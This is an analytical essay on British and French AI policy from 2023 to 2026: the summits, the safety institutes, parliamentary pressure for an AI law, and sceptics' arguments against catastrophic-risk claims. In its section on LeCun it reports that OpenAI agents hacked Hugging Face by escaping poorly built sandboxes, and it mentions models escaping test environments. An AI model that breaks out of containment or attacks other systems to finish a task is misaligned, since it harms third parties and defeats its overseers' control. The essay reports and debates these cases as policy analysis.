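Observers have credited Sunak with three motives: he believed the warnings, he wanted a role for Britain after Brexit, and he wanted a legacy.

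The case that Sunak acted from conviction rests on his spending and appointments. He redirected an industrial fund towards safety, put a public critic of the AI race in charge of it, and made the taskforce a permanent institute, which would have been unnecessary if he had only wanted a successful conference. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* describes him as "the driving force" behind the summit. It comes from the official committee that vets former ministers' jobs, which was considering a post for him at Anthropic, one of the companies whose chief executives he had met in May 2023. The job is poor evidence of what he believed in 2023, because he took it after leaving office and could have had other reasons to. Someone convinced that AI is dangerous might well join Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, but so might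 any former prime minister with good contacts in Silicon Valley.

Brexit had left Britain outside the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, it also lacked America's influence over the industry, Europe's market power and China's economic weight. But it had DeepMind, good universities and close relations with Washington. Bringing other countries together was one of the few ways it could influence AI rules. Donelan's foreword and Sunak's remark about a "geographical home" show that the government was thinking about Britain's place in the world.

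The evidence that Sunak was seeking a personal legacy is mostly circumstantial. His party was far behind in the polls, he closed the summit by interviewing Elon Musk on a stage in London, and GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*, a profile written after his defeat, called the summit his "crowning moment". But nearly every politician who believes in a cause also wants credit for it, so conviction and the desire for a legacy would lead to much the same behaviour.

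Conviction best explains why Sunak turned to catastrophic AI risk, while Brexit and his need for an achievement help explain why he did it through diplomacy. Both of those motives were already present in March 2023, when his government put growth first and declined to act on foundation models, so neither can explain on its own why he had changed course by June. The warnings about AI grew stronger in those months, and Sunak heard them in person, which suggests that conviction mattered. But the warnings alone don't explain the summit, because other leaders could read the same public letters and most of them did not organise one. Sunak's conviction also had limits, since he took no measure that would have obliged a developer to wait.

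### Labour's missing bill

Sunak had put off binding regulation of AI, but Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won under Keir Starmer. The King's Speech that month, in which the monarch reads out the new government's plans, mentioned finding the right legislation for these companies but did not include an AI bill. GZERO Media reported that the government had pulled the bill at the last minute and had not said why.

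Kyle's tone changed once he became technology secretary. He said he was dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the whole British state, and called for "a sense of statecraft" towards them. Ritchie and colleagues think that fear of losing foreign investment, especially from America, is one possible reason for the bill's delay. Donald Trump's return to office added another possible reason. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, warned that ministers might be holding the bill back to align themselves with Washington.

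Ministers have also defended the delay on its merits. One told Parliament's human rights committee, in published evidence, that "static forms of regulation" may be poorly suited to AI and that the government wanted rules it could adapt as it learned. The argument has some force, because a threshold written into law can be out of date within a year or two. But the speed of AI doesn't by itself justify having no law, since Parliament could pass a short act that gives a regulator the power to demand tests and leaves the details to be updated later.

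Starmer's government moved much faster on adoption. It asked Matt Clifford, the investor who had led the preparations for Bletchley, to find ways for the country to profit from AI. His *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025, proposed more computing power, more training and wider use of AI in public services. Kyle wrote in the introduction that Britain should lead in seizing the opportunities of AI "as we have done on AI safety", which suggested that Britain had already succeeded on safety. The same month, the government replaced the head of the competition regulator because it thought the regulator's plans did too little for growth.

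The plan kept the institute's testing. Clifford had worked for both governments, and Labour shifted its priorities without breaking with what Sunak had built.

### Safety becomes security

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, attack computer networks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic the same day.

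Many people saw the new name as a retreat and another concession to the Trump administration. Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, and the bill was being delayed further. Bias and speech were the parts of AI safety that American conservatives disliked most.

The government said it had only clarified the institute's purpose. The institute had always been more concerned with severe dangers than with everyday unfairness, and other regulators already dealt with discrimination. "Safety" had come to cover everything from rude chatbots to human extinction, while "security" made it clear to companies and foreign governments that the testers were looking for serious threats. The name also made the institute easier to defend as an economic asset. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) later made that argument to Andy Burnham's incoming government, saying that privileged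 access to models supported both national security and growth. It credited the institute with an AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people, though many of them probably check ordinary commercial products and would have jobs without the institute.

The government's account of the renaming fits the evidence on catastrophic risk better than the critics' account does. If the institute had been retreating from catastrophic risk, its work on loss of control should have declined, but it wrote to the prime minister about loss of control in November 2026. The critics were largely right about present harms, because the institute openly gave up part of that subject. Under either account, the new name and the timing of the announcement were probably aimed at Washington.

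### Parliament asks for a law

Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026, and by then MPs and peers were pressing for legislation. On 4 June, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond opened a debate on the case for an AI bill covering every sector (Hansard, 2026). In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. He used a procedure that gives backbenchers ten minutes to argue for a new law, and bills introduced this way rarely pass without the government's help.

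More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to support the ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The group, roughly one in twenty members of the two houses, also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

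A few days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Sobel also chairs this committee, but its members were mainly concerned with present harms such as biased profiling of prisoners, sexualised deepfakes and facial recognition. They wanted the law to put responsibility on the developers who shape a system instead of the often weaker organisations that use it.

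The proposals closest to Labour's 2024 promise came from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. In October it heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain that they had left over safety concerns, and then questioned the companies themselves (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand a model for testing or halt its deployment. Developers don't have to report serious incidents or prove that a model is safe before release. The law also doesn't adequately cover what they do with powerful models internally before release, or the publication of open weights, which nobody can recall afterwards.

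These demands call for different laws. A ban on superintelligence would do little for a tenant wrongly rejected by an algorithm, and an anti-discrimination regulator might not know how to contain a model that tries to escape its test environment. Ministers can therefore agree that AI needs attention and still object to each proposal. In September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In November, the government's reply to the human rights committee again emphasised the role of existing regulators.

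### Agreement abroad before a law at home

Burnham has put most of his effort into diplomacy. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would use the G20 to agree one set of global principles for frontier AI, as reported in Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He told delegates that the industry's own warnings of existential risk must be heeded. Hours earlier, Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI.

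Burnham did not join a separate initiative for global rules led by Norway and Finland, although more than 20 countries supported it. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, thought he should have. Jones attributed the decision to the government's wish to stay aligned with the United States, partly because Britain has special access to American models through the institute. If he is right, the voluntary arrangement that lets Britain study the risks also makes its ministers more reluctant to confront the country where most of the developers are. However, British officials have threatened the same companies with legislation if they are not open about new models, which is some evidence against this.

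On 30 November, Burnham justified what he called a change of posture to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the business committee's chair, Byrne (2026), he read from the institute's letter of the day before. In it, the institute reported that companies were using AI to build their next models and that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed.

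Burnham's reasons partly repeat those of 2023. The weekend before, he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, both of whom had met Sunak in May 2023. Unlike Sunak at that time, Burnham had a state laboratory to check what the companies told him. He credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it a "global asset".

Burnham wants the G20 to agree on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out the same day:

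- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks. Burnham suggested to the MPs that the experts might work inside the laboratories.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The business committee wants several of the same things in British law. When MPs asked Burnham whether he would introduce an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He conceded that the cyber security bill before Parliament does not fully deal with AI, and that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the G20 summit. The government has set no timetable for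 an AI law.

This order is defensible because most frontier developers are in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British courts, and a company that dislikes British rules can launch its products elsewhere first. Common standards would remove much of the incentive to do so. But Britain could meanwhile require any company that sells a frontier model in the country to let the institute test it, without needing anyone else's consent. A domestic law might even strengthen Burnham's negotiating position, because he would be asking other countries to adopt something Britain had tried.

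Agreement is also difficult to reach in the G20 because it includes both the United States and China and works by consensus. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a report by Politico, described American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight schedule as obstacles to the plan. Burnham seems to have adapted his language to the American reservations. He told the MPs that he was calling his principles "guardrails" because Trump had used the word.

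The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham hopes to conclude the Manchester Compact at a summit in November 2027. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) warned that this timeline could change considerably, judging by Burnham's first four months in office. If the timeline holds and Britain waits for the summit's outcome before legislating, Labour's promise of binding rules will be more than three years old by the time ministers bring a bill to Parliament.

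## How did France come to put innovation first?

France chose to treat AI mainly as an economic opportunity in 2018, seven years before it hosted a summit on the subject. In March of that year, the mathematician Cédric Villani delivered a report on AI to the government, and Macron announced a national strategy with four priorities: research and higher education, open data, help for the industries that AI would change most, and an ethical framework. The budget for the first phase, which ran until 2022, had no separate heading for ethics. Just under half of the €1.3 billion that the state spent in this phase went to research, and more than a quarter to defence and security, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national Court of Auditors.

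Ministers announced a second phase in November 2021, which was meant to spread AI through the economy. ChatGPT came out a year later, and the auditors note that the government had not anticipated generative AI. The government moved money towards the French companies that were starting to build generative models, and its national AI coordinator met many of the founders before they set up their firms. ChatGPT also helped to change policy in Britain, where the prime minister discussed extinction with the leading developers. French officials were more concerned that France had almost no such developers of its own.

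### The Generative AI Committee

On 19 September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a Generative AI Committee, which she had promised in August at a conference of business leaders. She gave it six months to propose changes to the national strategy, and its mandate did not mention extreme risks. The press release announcing its members, Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023), says that France had to train more AI specialists, invest in French innovation and define suitable rules for each sector to prevent abuses. It also describes mastery of algorithms as part of a "battle for sovereignty".

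Borne appointed two chairs. Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies how innovation drives growth, later shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for that work. He said the committee would look at jobs, growth and inequality, and at how France could close the gap with American and Chinese investment. Anne Bouverot chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, an elite Paris university. Her main worries about AI were bias, discrimination and concentrated power, according to *Introduction to French AI Policy*, a critical overview from 2024. Its author belonged to France's small AI safety community and was working with the government on AI governance.

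Of the other thirteen members, five worked for companies: Joëlle Barral of Google, Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Bernard Charlès of the software firm Dassault Systèmes, and Nozha Boujemaa of the retailer Decathlon, who co-chaired an OECD group of AI experts. Cédric O, a former digital minister, was a consultant and had invested in Mistral. Isabelle Ryl ran a Paris AI research institute, and Gaël Varoquaux and Luc Julia were also AI specialists. The rest were Gilles Babinet, president of the National Digital Council, the law professor Alexandra Bensamoun, the trade unionist Franca Salis-Madinier, and Martin Tisné, a co-founder of the Open Government Partnership. LeCun and Mensch were well-known sceptics of catastrophic risk from AI, and no member was a prominent proponent of the opposing view.

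This membership suited the committee's mandate, since a government that wants an AI industry will naturally consult people who are building one. But the committee also had to judge how dangerous AI was and whether governments should restrict open models. Meta and Mistral both published model weights, so they had a commercial interest in the answer. Members served in a personal capacity and held hearings with about 600 experts and stakeholders. They approved the final text by majority consensus, so it is hard to tell how much any one member shaped it.

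Sunak, by contrast, had put Ian Hogarth, a public critic of the AI race, in charge of Britain's taskforce three months earlier. Each government mostly got the advice one would expect from the adviser it chose.

### How the committee judged the risks

In March 2024, the committee, by then called the AI Commission, published *AI: Our Ambition for France*. The first part is titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". In one chapter, the committee said that people should not be afraid of AI, but advised vigilance.

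The committee began with history. People once feared that the speed of trains would blind passengers, which proved unfounded, and in 1900 they feared being electrocuted in the street. Other fears were justified. Railways caused serious accidents, and the authorities had to respond. The committee argued that governments should likewise respond to the risks of AI, but in proportion, so that society does not lose the benefits.

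This comparison is a good argument for ordinary safety regulation, which is roughly what the committee wanted, but it has little bearing on catastrophic risk. Engineers made railways safer by learning from accidents, and no accident was bad enough to prevent them from trying again. People who warn about frontier AI fear a first failure too large for anyone to correct. They may be wrong about how likely that is, but the history of railways cannot show whether they are.

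The committee then turned to the May 2023 public statement in which AI experts called the risk of extinction a global priority. The committee's footnote cites the wrong document, the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training, and gives the number of signatories as 60 when there were hundreds. These errors suggest that the committee had not studied the warnings very closely. The committee replied that no AI could yet surpass humans at every task, "let alone" threaten humanity. Such prospects were "still hypothetical and may never materialize", so they could not be "the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". But the committee still called for vigilance, so it wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems.

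That reply concerns the AI of 2024, whereas the signatories were mainly worried about its successors. In a later chapter, the committee did tell readers to prepare for machines that would gradually overtake humans in more and more areas, at an uncertain date. In its bad scenario, information bubbles weaken democracy, workers feel out of place beside ever more competent machines, and a few companies hold the best technology and take most of the profit. The committee accepted that machines might become more capable than people at most things, but it did not discuss whether people would still be able to control them. It was calm mainly because it expected change to be gradual, which helps only if governments notice the danger and act faster than the technology improves.

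### The risks it took seriously

*Introduction to French AI Policy* is too harsh in accusing the committee of dismissing most risks from AI. The committee sorted the risks into three groups: imperfections such as errors and bias, malicious use, and systemic risks to society. It was fairly relaxed about malicious use. It saw no sign that AI would permanently favour cybercriminals over defenders, if defenders used it too. It also cited a study by the American research organisation RAND to argue that AI did not make biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search did.

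The committee was much more worried about concentrated power. One American company had 80% of the world market for designing graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and three American companies captured 80% of the growth in French spending on cloud services. The committee feared that if the same few firms also controlled the leading models, they would take the profits and states would lose their freedom to act.

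It predicted that AI would create jobs overall but eliminate some occupations and hurt others. Translators, actors and illustrators faced what it called an existential challenge. It gave little space to other existential risks.

The committee's most distinctively French concern was for language and culture. It wrote that a French person asked who made the first aeroplane flight will say Clément Ader, while an American will name the Wright brothers. ChatGPT named the Wright brothers in both countries. The committee attributed this to the training data, since 93% of the data used to train GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was in English. The Wright brothers also have the better claim, which weakens the example but not the general point. A country whose schools and newspapers rely on such tools could gradually lose control of its own points of reference.

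Pouget saw these concerns as the start of an alternative account of AI risk that might appeal to the many countries most worried about missing out on AI. But he thought France would have to convince them that its concerns were genuine and not just a way to protect its own companies. Doubt about France's motives is reasonable, because its remedy for both concentrated power and cultural loss was largely to have more AI companies in France and Europe. That remedy doesn't address loss of control, because a model that escaped its developers would be just as dangerous if a French company had built it.

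### Open models and the fear of falling behind

Open-weight models bring safety into conflict with industrial policy because nobody can recall the weights once a developer has published them. The committee concluded that open models posed no significantly greater risk than closed ones. It acknowledged that they cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and made it easier to create images of people without their consent. But models with these abilities were already widely available online, so restricting new ones would not reduce the harm, and users could get around some of the safeguards on closed models anyway. Openness also let outsiders inspect models and help repair their flaws, allowed companies to adapt models instead of training their own from scratch, which saved energy, and made it easier for newcomers to enter the market.

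This was a reasonable case for publishing the models of early 2024, but it depended on what those models could do, so it does not extend to all later ones. If a future model gave real help to someone making a pathogen, the availability of weaker models would be no reason to publish it. The committee asked for more outside evaluation of open models, which might catch such a case, but in its chapter on them it did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before its developer should keep the weights private.

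The committee wrote with more urgency about France's economic position: "It's a race against time." Investment in AI was 20 times higher in the United States than in France, or three to four times higher after adjusting for the size of the two economies. Between 2001 and 2022, wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States and 14% in France, and the committee blamed part of the gap on France's failure in earlier digital industries. It estimated that AI could double France's annual growth for a time and add €250 billion to €420 billion to GDP after ten years.

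This fear also affected how the committee saw other countries' safety rules. An order by President Biden required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. According to Pouget, the committee described the rule as an attempt to slow down foreign AI, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination. He notes that Washington had imposed reporting requirements on its own AI companies too. Once French officials suspected that safety rules were meant to keep rivals out, they could see every new warning from an American company as part of the same plan. The suspicion also influenced French resistance to strict rules for powerful models in the EU AI Act negotiations.

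The committee's priorities are clearest in its budget. The committee proposed spending about €27 billion over five years, including €7.7 billion on a European AI chip industry and €5.5 billion on digital public services. Evaluating AI systems would receive €15 million, or about 0.06% of the total. Britain had given its taskforce £100 million, roughly eight times as much, for a shorter period, and had no overall plan of comparable size.

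Yet the committee also supported some rules. It recommended that France use its summit to found a World AI Organization, in which governments would share power equally with researchers, companies and other groups. The organisation would set binding standards for AI systems and regularly assess the science, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. Sunak had not asked for binding rules at Bletchley. But the organisation would take years to negotiate, and France could invest at full speed in the meantime.

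### INESIA, an institute to build trust

France's evaluation institute, INESIA, followed from the committee's advice. The committee opposed a single "AI Safety Office" because it expected AI to spread into every sector. It thought the regulators for medicine, finance and other fields should each learn to deal with AI and should share technical expertise. In May 2024, the government announced a joint evaluation centre of Inria and LNE, two of the four bodies that later formed INESIA.

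Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, runs it with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, whose job is to help French companies grow. InDiplomacy quotes Chappaz as saying the institute would help "to build trust, and enable all the people to use AI in confidence". LNE likewise says the institute's purposes are national security and public trust, which LNE considers necessary for the widespread adoption of AI. A government dossier from the same week, Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), discusses the institute in a passage on how the French should "tame" AI, alongside teacher support, talks with trade unions and public discussions in "AI cafés".

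Sunak had founded the British institute so that sudden advances in AI would not take the country by surprise. The French government was at least as worried that people would be too suspicious of AI to use it. An institute can both watch for such advances and reassure the public, and the tests might be the same, but one meant to reassure has some reason to keep quiet about alarming results. In France the defence secretariat's role counters this incentive, because security officials gain little from making AI look safer than it is.

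The state had set aside €36 million of its investment plan for evaluating and securing models, and the auditors list INESIA under this budget line. By 30 June 2025 it had not committed any of the money or chosen a body to manage it. Even so, France was the only EU member state to belong in its own right to the international network of AI safety institutes. It was more active on safety than its European neighbours, though well behind Britain.

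### The Paris summit

At the end of the Bletchley meeting, France had offered to host a later summit, and Macron's government soon changed the summit's subject. Bouverot and Tisné both came from the committee, Bouverot to lead the preparations and Tisné as one of five envoys, each responsible for a theme. The auditors list the themes as AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trustworthy AI, and global governance.

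Safety therefore went from the whole agenda to part of one of five themes. The envoy for that theme was Guillaume Poupard, former head of ANSSI, the state cybersecurity agency. The envoy for innovation, Roxanne Varza, ran Station F, a very large Paris start-up campus. *Introduction to French AI Policy* warned in mid-2024 that none of the organisers seemed to expect catastrophic risk in the coming years, and that the summit might lose most of its safety content unless someone restored it.

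The International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, came out on 29 January 2025, in time for the leaders to discuss it. Yoshua Bengio and nearly 100 other experts had reviewed the evidence on malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, much the same three categories the French committee had used, and recorded their disagreement over how likely loss of control was. Macron's government could have based a session on the report without endorsing any prediction of catastrophe. Instead, scientific discussion took place mainly in the two days of conferences before the leaders met, and the leaders' closing statement did not take up the report's findings. The leaders also did little with the promises companies had made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the Paris meeting.

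Some technical work on security did go ahead. On 7 February, ANSSI presented a guide to the cyber risks of AI systems, co-signed by 19 international partners. The French government also announced a new security ranking of AI systems, to help people choose systems for high-risk settings, and a comparison of the energy use of more than 200 models. These projects dealt with efficiency and with attacks on AI systems, but hardly at all with what a very capable model might do on its own.

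The leaders met on 10 and 11 February, with India as co-chair and representatives of more than 100 countries present. They and their partners launched Current AI, a foundation to support AI in the public interest, and a coalition of about a hundred members on the environmental impact of AI. Some participants signed a declaration on keeping humans in control of weapons that use AI. The summit did not create a World AI Organization.

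The €109 billion that Macron announced at the summit got more attention than any of this. Private investors had promised the money over several years, mostly for data centres. It was about a hundred times the French state's budget for the whole second phase of its AI strategy, so if the investors deliver, the summit will probably have done more for French computing capacity than all the earlier public programmes. One of the largest projects is a data centre campus near Paris, backed by the state investment bank Bpifrance, an Emirati fund and two AI companies. Its planned capacity is 1.4 gigawatts, more than most French nuclear reactors produce. Nuclear electricity was a large part of France's appeal to investors.

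### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign

The closing statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, placed almost no binding obligations on signatories. This makes it harder to explain the two refusals to sign as attempts to avoid such obligations.

Downing Street was concerned about national security and also said that the text lacked practical clarity on how the world should govern AI. British officials denied that they were following Washington, noting that Britain had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. The security concern fits with Britain's decision to rename its institute three days later. It is less clear why Britain would consider an incomplete statement worse than none, since it had signed equally vague texts before. Keir Starmer's government was also trying to build good relations with the new American president, and it had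 little to lose by refusing to sign alongside the United States.

The American government did not publish a detailed explanation, so the best evidence of its reasons is Vance's speech on the second day of the summit. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, attacked European rules that burden American technology companies, and warned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments. China was among the signatories. The Trump administration was also removing political language such as "inclusive" and "sustainable" from its own agencies, so the title alone may have deterred it from signing.

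Macron's government had played down safety and courted investors, but it still failed to get an American signature. Both governments wanted faster AI development, but the Trump administration did not share France's desire for international institutions or less American dominance.

### Success or missed opportunity?

The sharpest criticism came from people who worked on frontier AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity. Bengio made a similar criticism, arguing that the science showed major risks and that leaders should take their timescale far more seriously. Amodei had commercial reasons to present his company's technology as powerful, but Bengio did not sell models, and the report he had just published reflected the views of experts nominated by some 30 governments.

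The summit also had defenders, who mostly judged it by different aims. The auditors called it a success that confirmed France's standing in international discussions on AI. About twice as many countries signed in Paris as at Bletchley. Many of them have no frontier developers to regulate, but AI will affect their workers, languages and power grids. Before the summit, Pouget argued that openness and innovation would inspire these countries more than a focus on future dangers. He also warned that France needed to do more than deny the British and American account of risk, because its own experts and public wanted caution.

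Both sides have a point, but the critics' case is stronger. France could have widened the agenda without shrinking the part on frontier models. With six days of events, the organisers had time to discuss jobs and energy and still ask the companies whether they had kept the promises they made in Seoul.

For the rest of 2025, the government focused on getting French companies to use AI. In July it launched a plan called "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), under which it wanted all large French groups, 80% of small and medium-sized firms and half of very small ones to use AI by 2030. Only 13% of small and medium-sized firms used it at the time. The government also aimed to train 15 million people under the plan.

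The Cour des comptes, the state's audit body, reviewed the whole strategy in November 2025 and mainly criticised the government for moving too slowly. By mid-2025, ministries had paid out only 35% of the money for the second phase, and schools, small firms and the civil service were all behind. The auditors mentioned that criminals could use AI to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but none of their ten recommendations deals with catastrophic risk, and the one on trustworthy AI also covers energy use. Macron would convene governments and companies on AI safety a year later, in November 2026.

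## What do risk-sceptical actors argue, and how do they influence governments?

Yann LeCun and Arthur Mensch, who advised the French government on generative AI in 2023, were still dismissing the risk of catastrophe in the autumn of 2026. They and other sceptics mostly make four arguments: that present methods will not produce dangerously autonomous AI, that talk of danger helps leading companies keep out rivals, that restricting open-weight models concentrates power, and that focusing on distant risks distracts from present harms. Only the first argument is about how dangerous AI is, so the others could be correct even if a catastrophe were likely.

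### Present methods will not produce dangerous autonomy

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. He told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. He now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded with a reported $1 billion from investors (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

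LeCun accepts that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, handle sequences of symbols well. But he argues that text contains little of what an animal or child knows about the physical world, and that a child learns more by watching that world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said AI can prove theorems while robots still fail at chores that a ten-year-old can do without training (JRJ, a Chinese financial site, 2026). AMI is therefore building "world models", which predict how an action will change physical surroundings. LeCun also expects AI to improve gradually, field by field. He told the Seoul audience that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that an AI takeover is science fiction, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026).

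He made one exception that day, for mathematics and software development, and said that in other fields AI only reproduces knowledge that people already have. Six weeks later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, replied that Alpöge had guided the model for months and that it could not have succeeded alone. The need for guidance matters for how autonomous AI is, but less for how dangerous it is, because people with bad intentions can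 guide a model too.

LeCun's exception for software also weakens his argument, because an AI would need software skills to break into computer networks or help build its successor. It could attack a power grid without being able to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun says he has "zero concerns" about such incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, or closed environments, meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise held OpenAI's management responsible.

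Someone who worries about losing control of AI can accept this diagnosis. Safety researchers have long feared systems that pursue their assigned tasks by means nobody wanted, and an agent that hacks another company to complete its task is a small example. The two sides still disagree about whether engineers can keep containing AI systems as those systems get better at finding gaps in their safeguards. LeCun thinks they can, and says that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. But aircraft makers have to satisfy a regulator before their planes carry passengers, so the comparison supports compulsory standards for AI.

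LeCun's argument is also less reassuring because his own company, AMI, is trying to overcome the limitation he cites in today's AI. If it succeeds, its systems will understand and act in the physical world, and their safety will depend entirely on good design. LeCun has a financial interest in persuading investors that language models are a dead end, though he was a well-known sceptic of catastrophic risk before he founded AMI.

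### Talk of danger protects the leading firms

Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, attacks the motives of people who warn about AI risk. In June 2026, he accused his American competitors of "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing) that would entrench monopolies (franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). On 15 September, as more people in the United States called for a slowdown, Mistral accused some companies of using the moment to strengthen their market position (Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA*, 2026). Two weeks later, Mensch told CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026).

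The economics behind the charge are sound. Many costs of obeying a rule are fixed, so a small developer pays about as much as a large one for a safety test or a legal team. In June 2026, investors valued Anthropic at roughly $965 billion and Mistral at about €11.7 billion, according to The Next Web, so the same bill would be about 70 times larger for Mistral as a share of its value. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, makes the same charge against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose strategy he calls "regulatory capture". He means that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet (Fortune, 2026).

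A warning can be both profitable and true, and Bengio gives much the same warning without selling any models. The leading companies' conduct also fits Mensch's theory poorly. When the EU was writing its AI Act in 2023, Google asked negotiators to reject special duties for the most capable models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threatened for a time to leave Europe. Microsoft accepted duties if they applied only to the most capable models, which would have burdened its partner OpenAI and spared newcomers. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for regulation, which makes Mensch's suspicion more plausible than it would have been in 2023. Yet on 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not meet the company's safety standards, an expensive decision that is hard to explain if the company's warnings are only marketing.

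Restrictions on one AI company can also help its rivals. Mistral benefited when the US applied export controls to Anthropic in June 2026. Mistral's new marketing chief, Brian Hall, thanked "Anthropic and the US government" for showing why Mistral's position was so interesting.

Mensch's charge of negligence is hard to reconcile with his suspicion of regulation, because outside inspection is an obvious remedy if some of his rivals are negligent. He told CNBC that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. Mistral supplies such monitoring systems to its business customers. His argument is useful when governments decide how to write the rules, since a law that exempts small developers, or applies only above a certain level of capability, does much less to protect the leading developers.

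### Restricting open models concentrates power

Companies that rent out a closed model can raise its price, keep customers' data, compete with those customers or cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this power over its users. Mensch made this case to businesses in July 2026, though Stan (2026) observes in *Mistral CEO* that the advice steers them towards Mistral. He had made the same argument about states at the New Delhi summit in February, warning that a few companies could gain too much geopolitical leverage (Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, 2026).

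Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that the army should not let Anthropic's Mythos model scan its code, because the resulting dependence would be nearly impossible to reverse, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. The June export controls made this worry concrete by showing that Washington could interrupt foreigners' access to an American model. Mistral's customers are less exposed to this risk, but Mensch conceded that month that his company did "not yet own the best language models".

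But publishing a model is also irreversible. In 2023, Mistral's first model gave detailed instructions for making a bomb, which the main American models refused to give. Mensch told Sifted that this "was not a mistake" and compared models to a programming language, which people can also use to write malware. Like the French committee's case for openness, his argument holds only while models are not very dangerous. At the inquiry, however, Mensch said that modern models can orchestrate attacks, and that Mistral's or Chinese models could find the same software flaws as Mythos.

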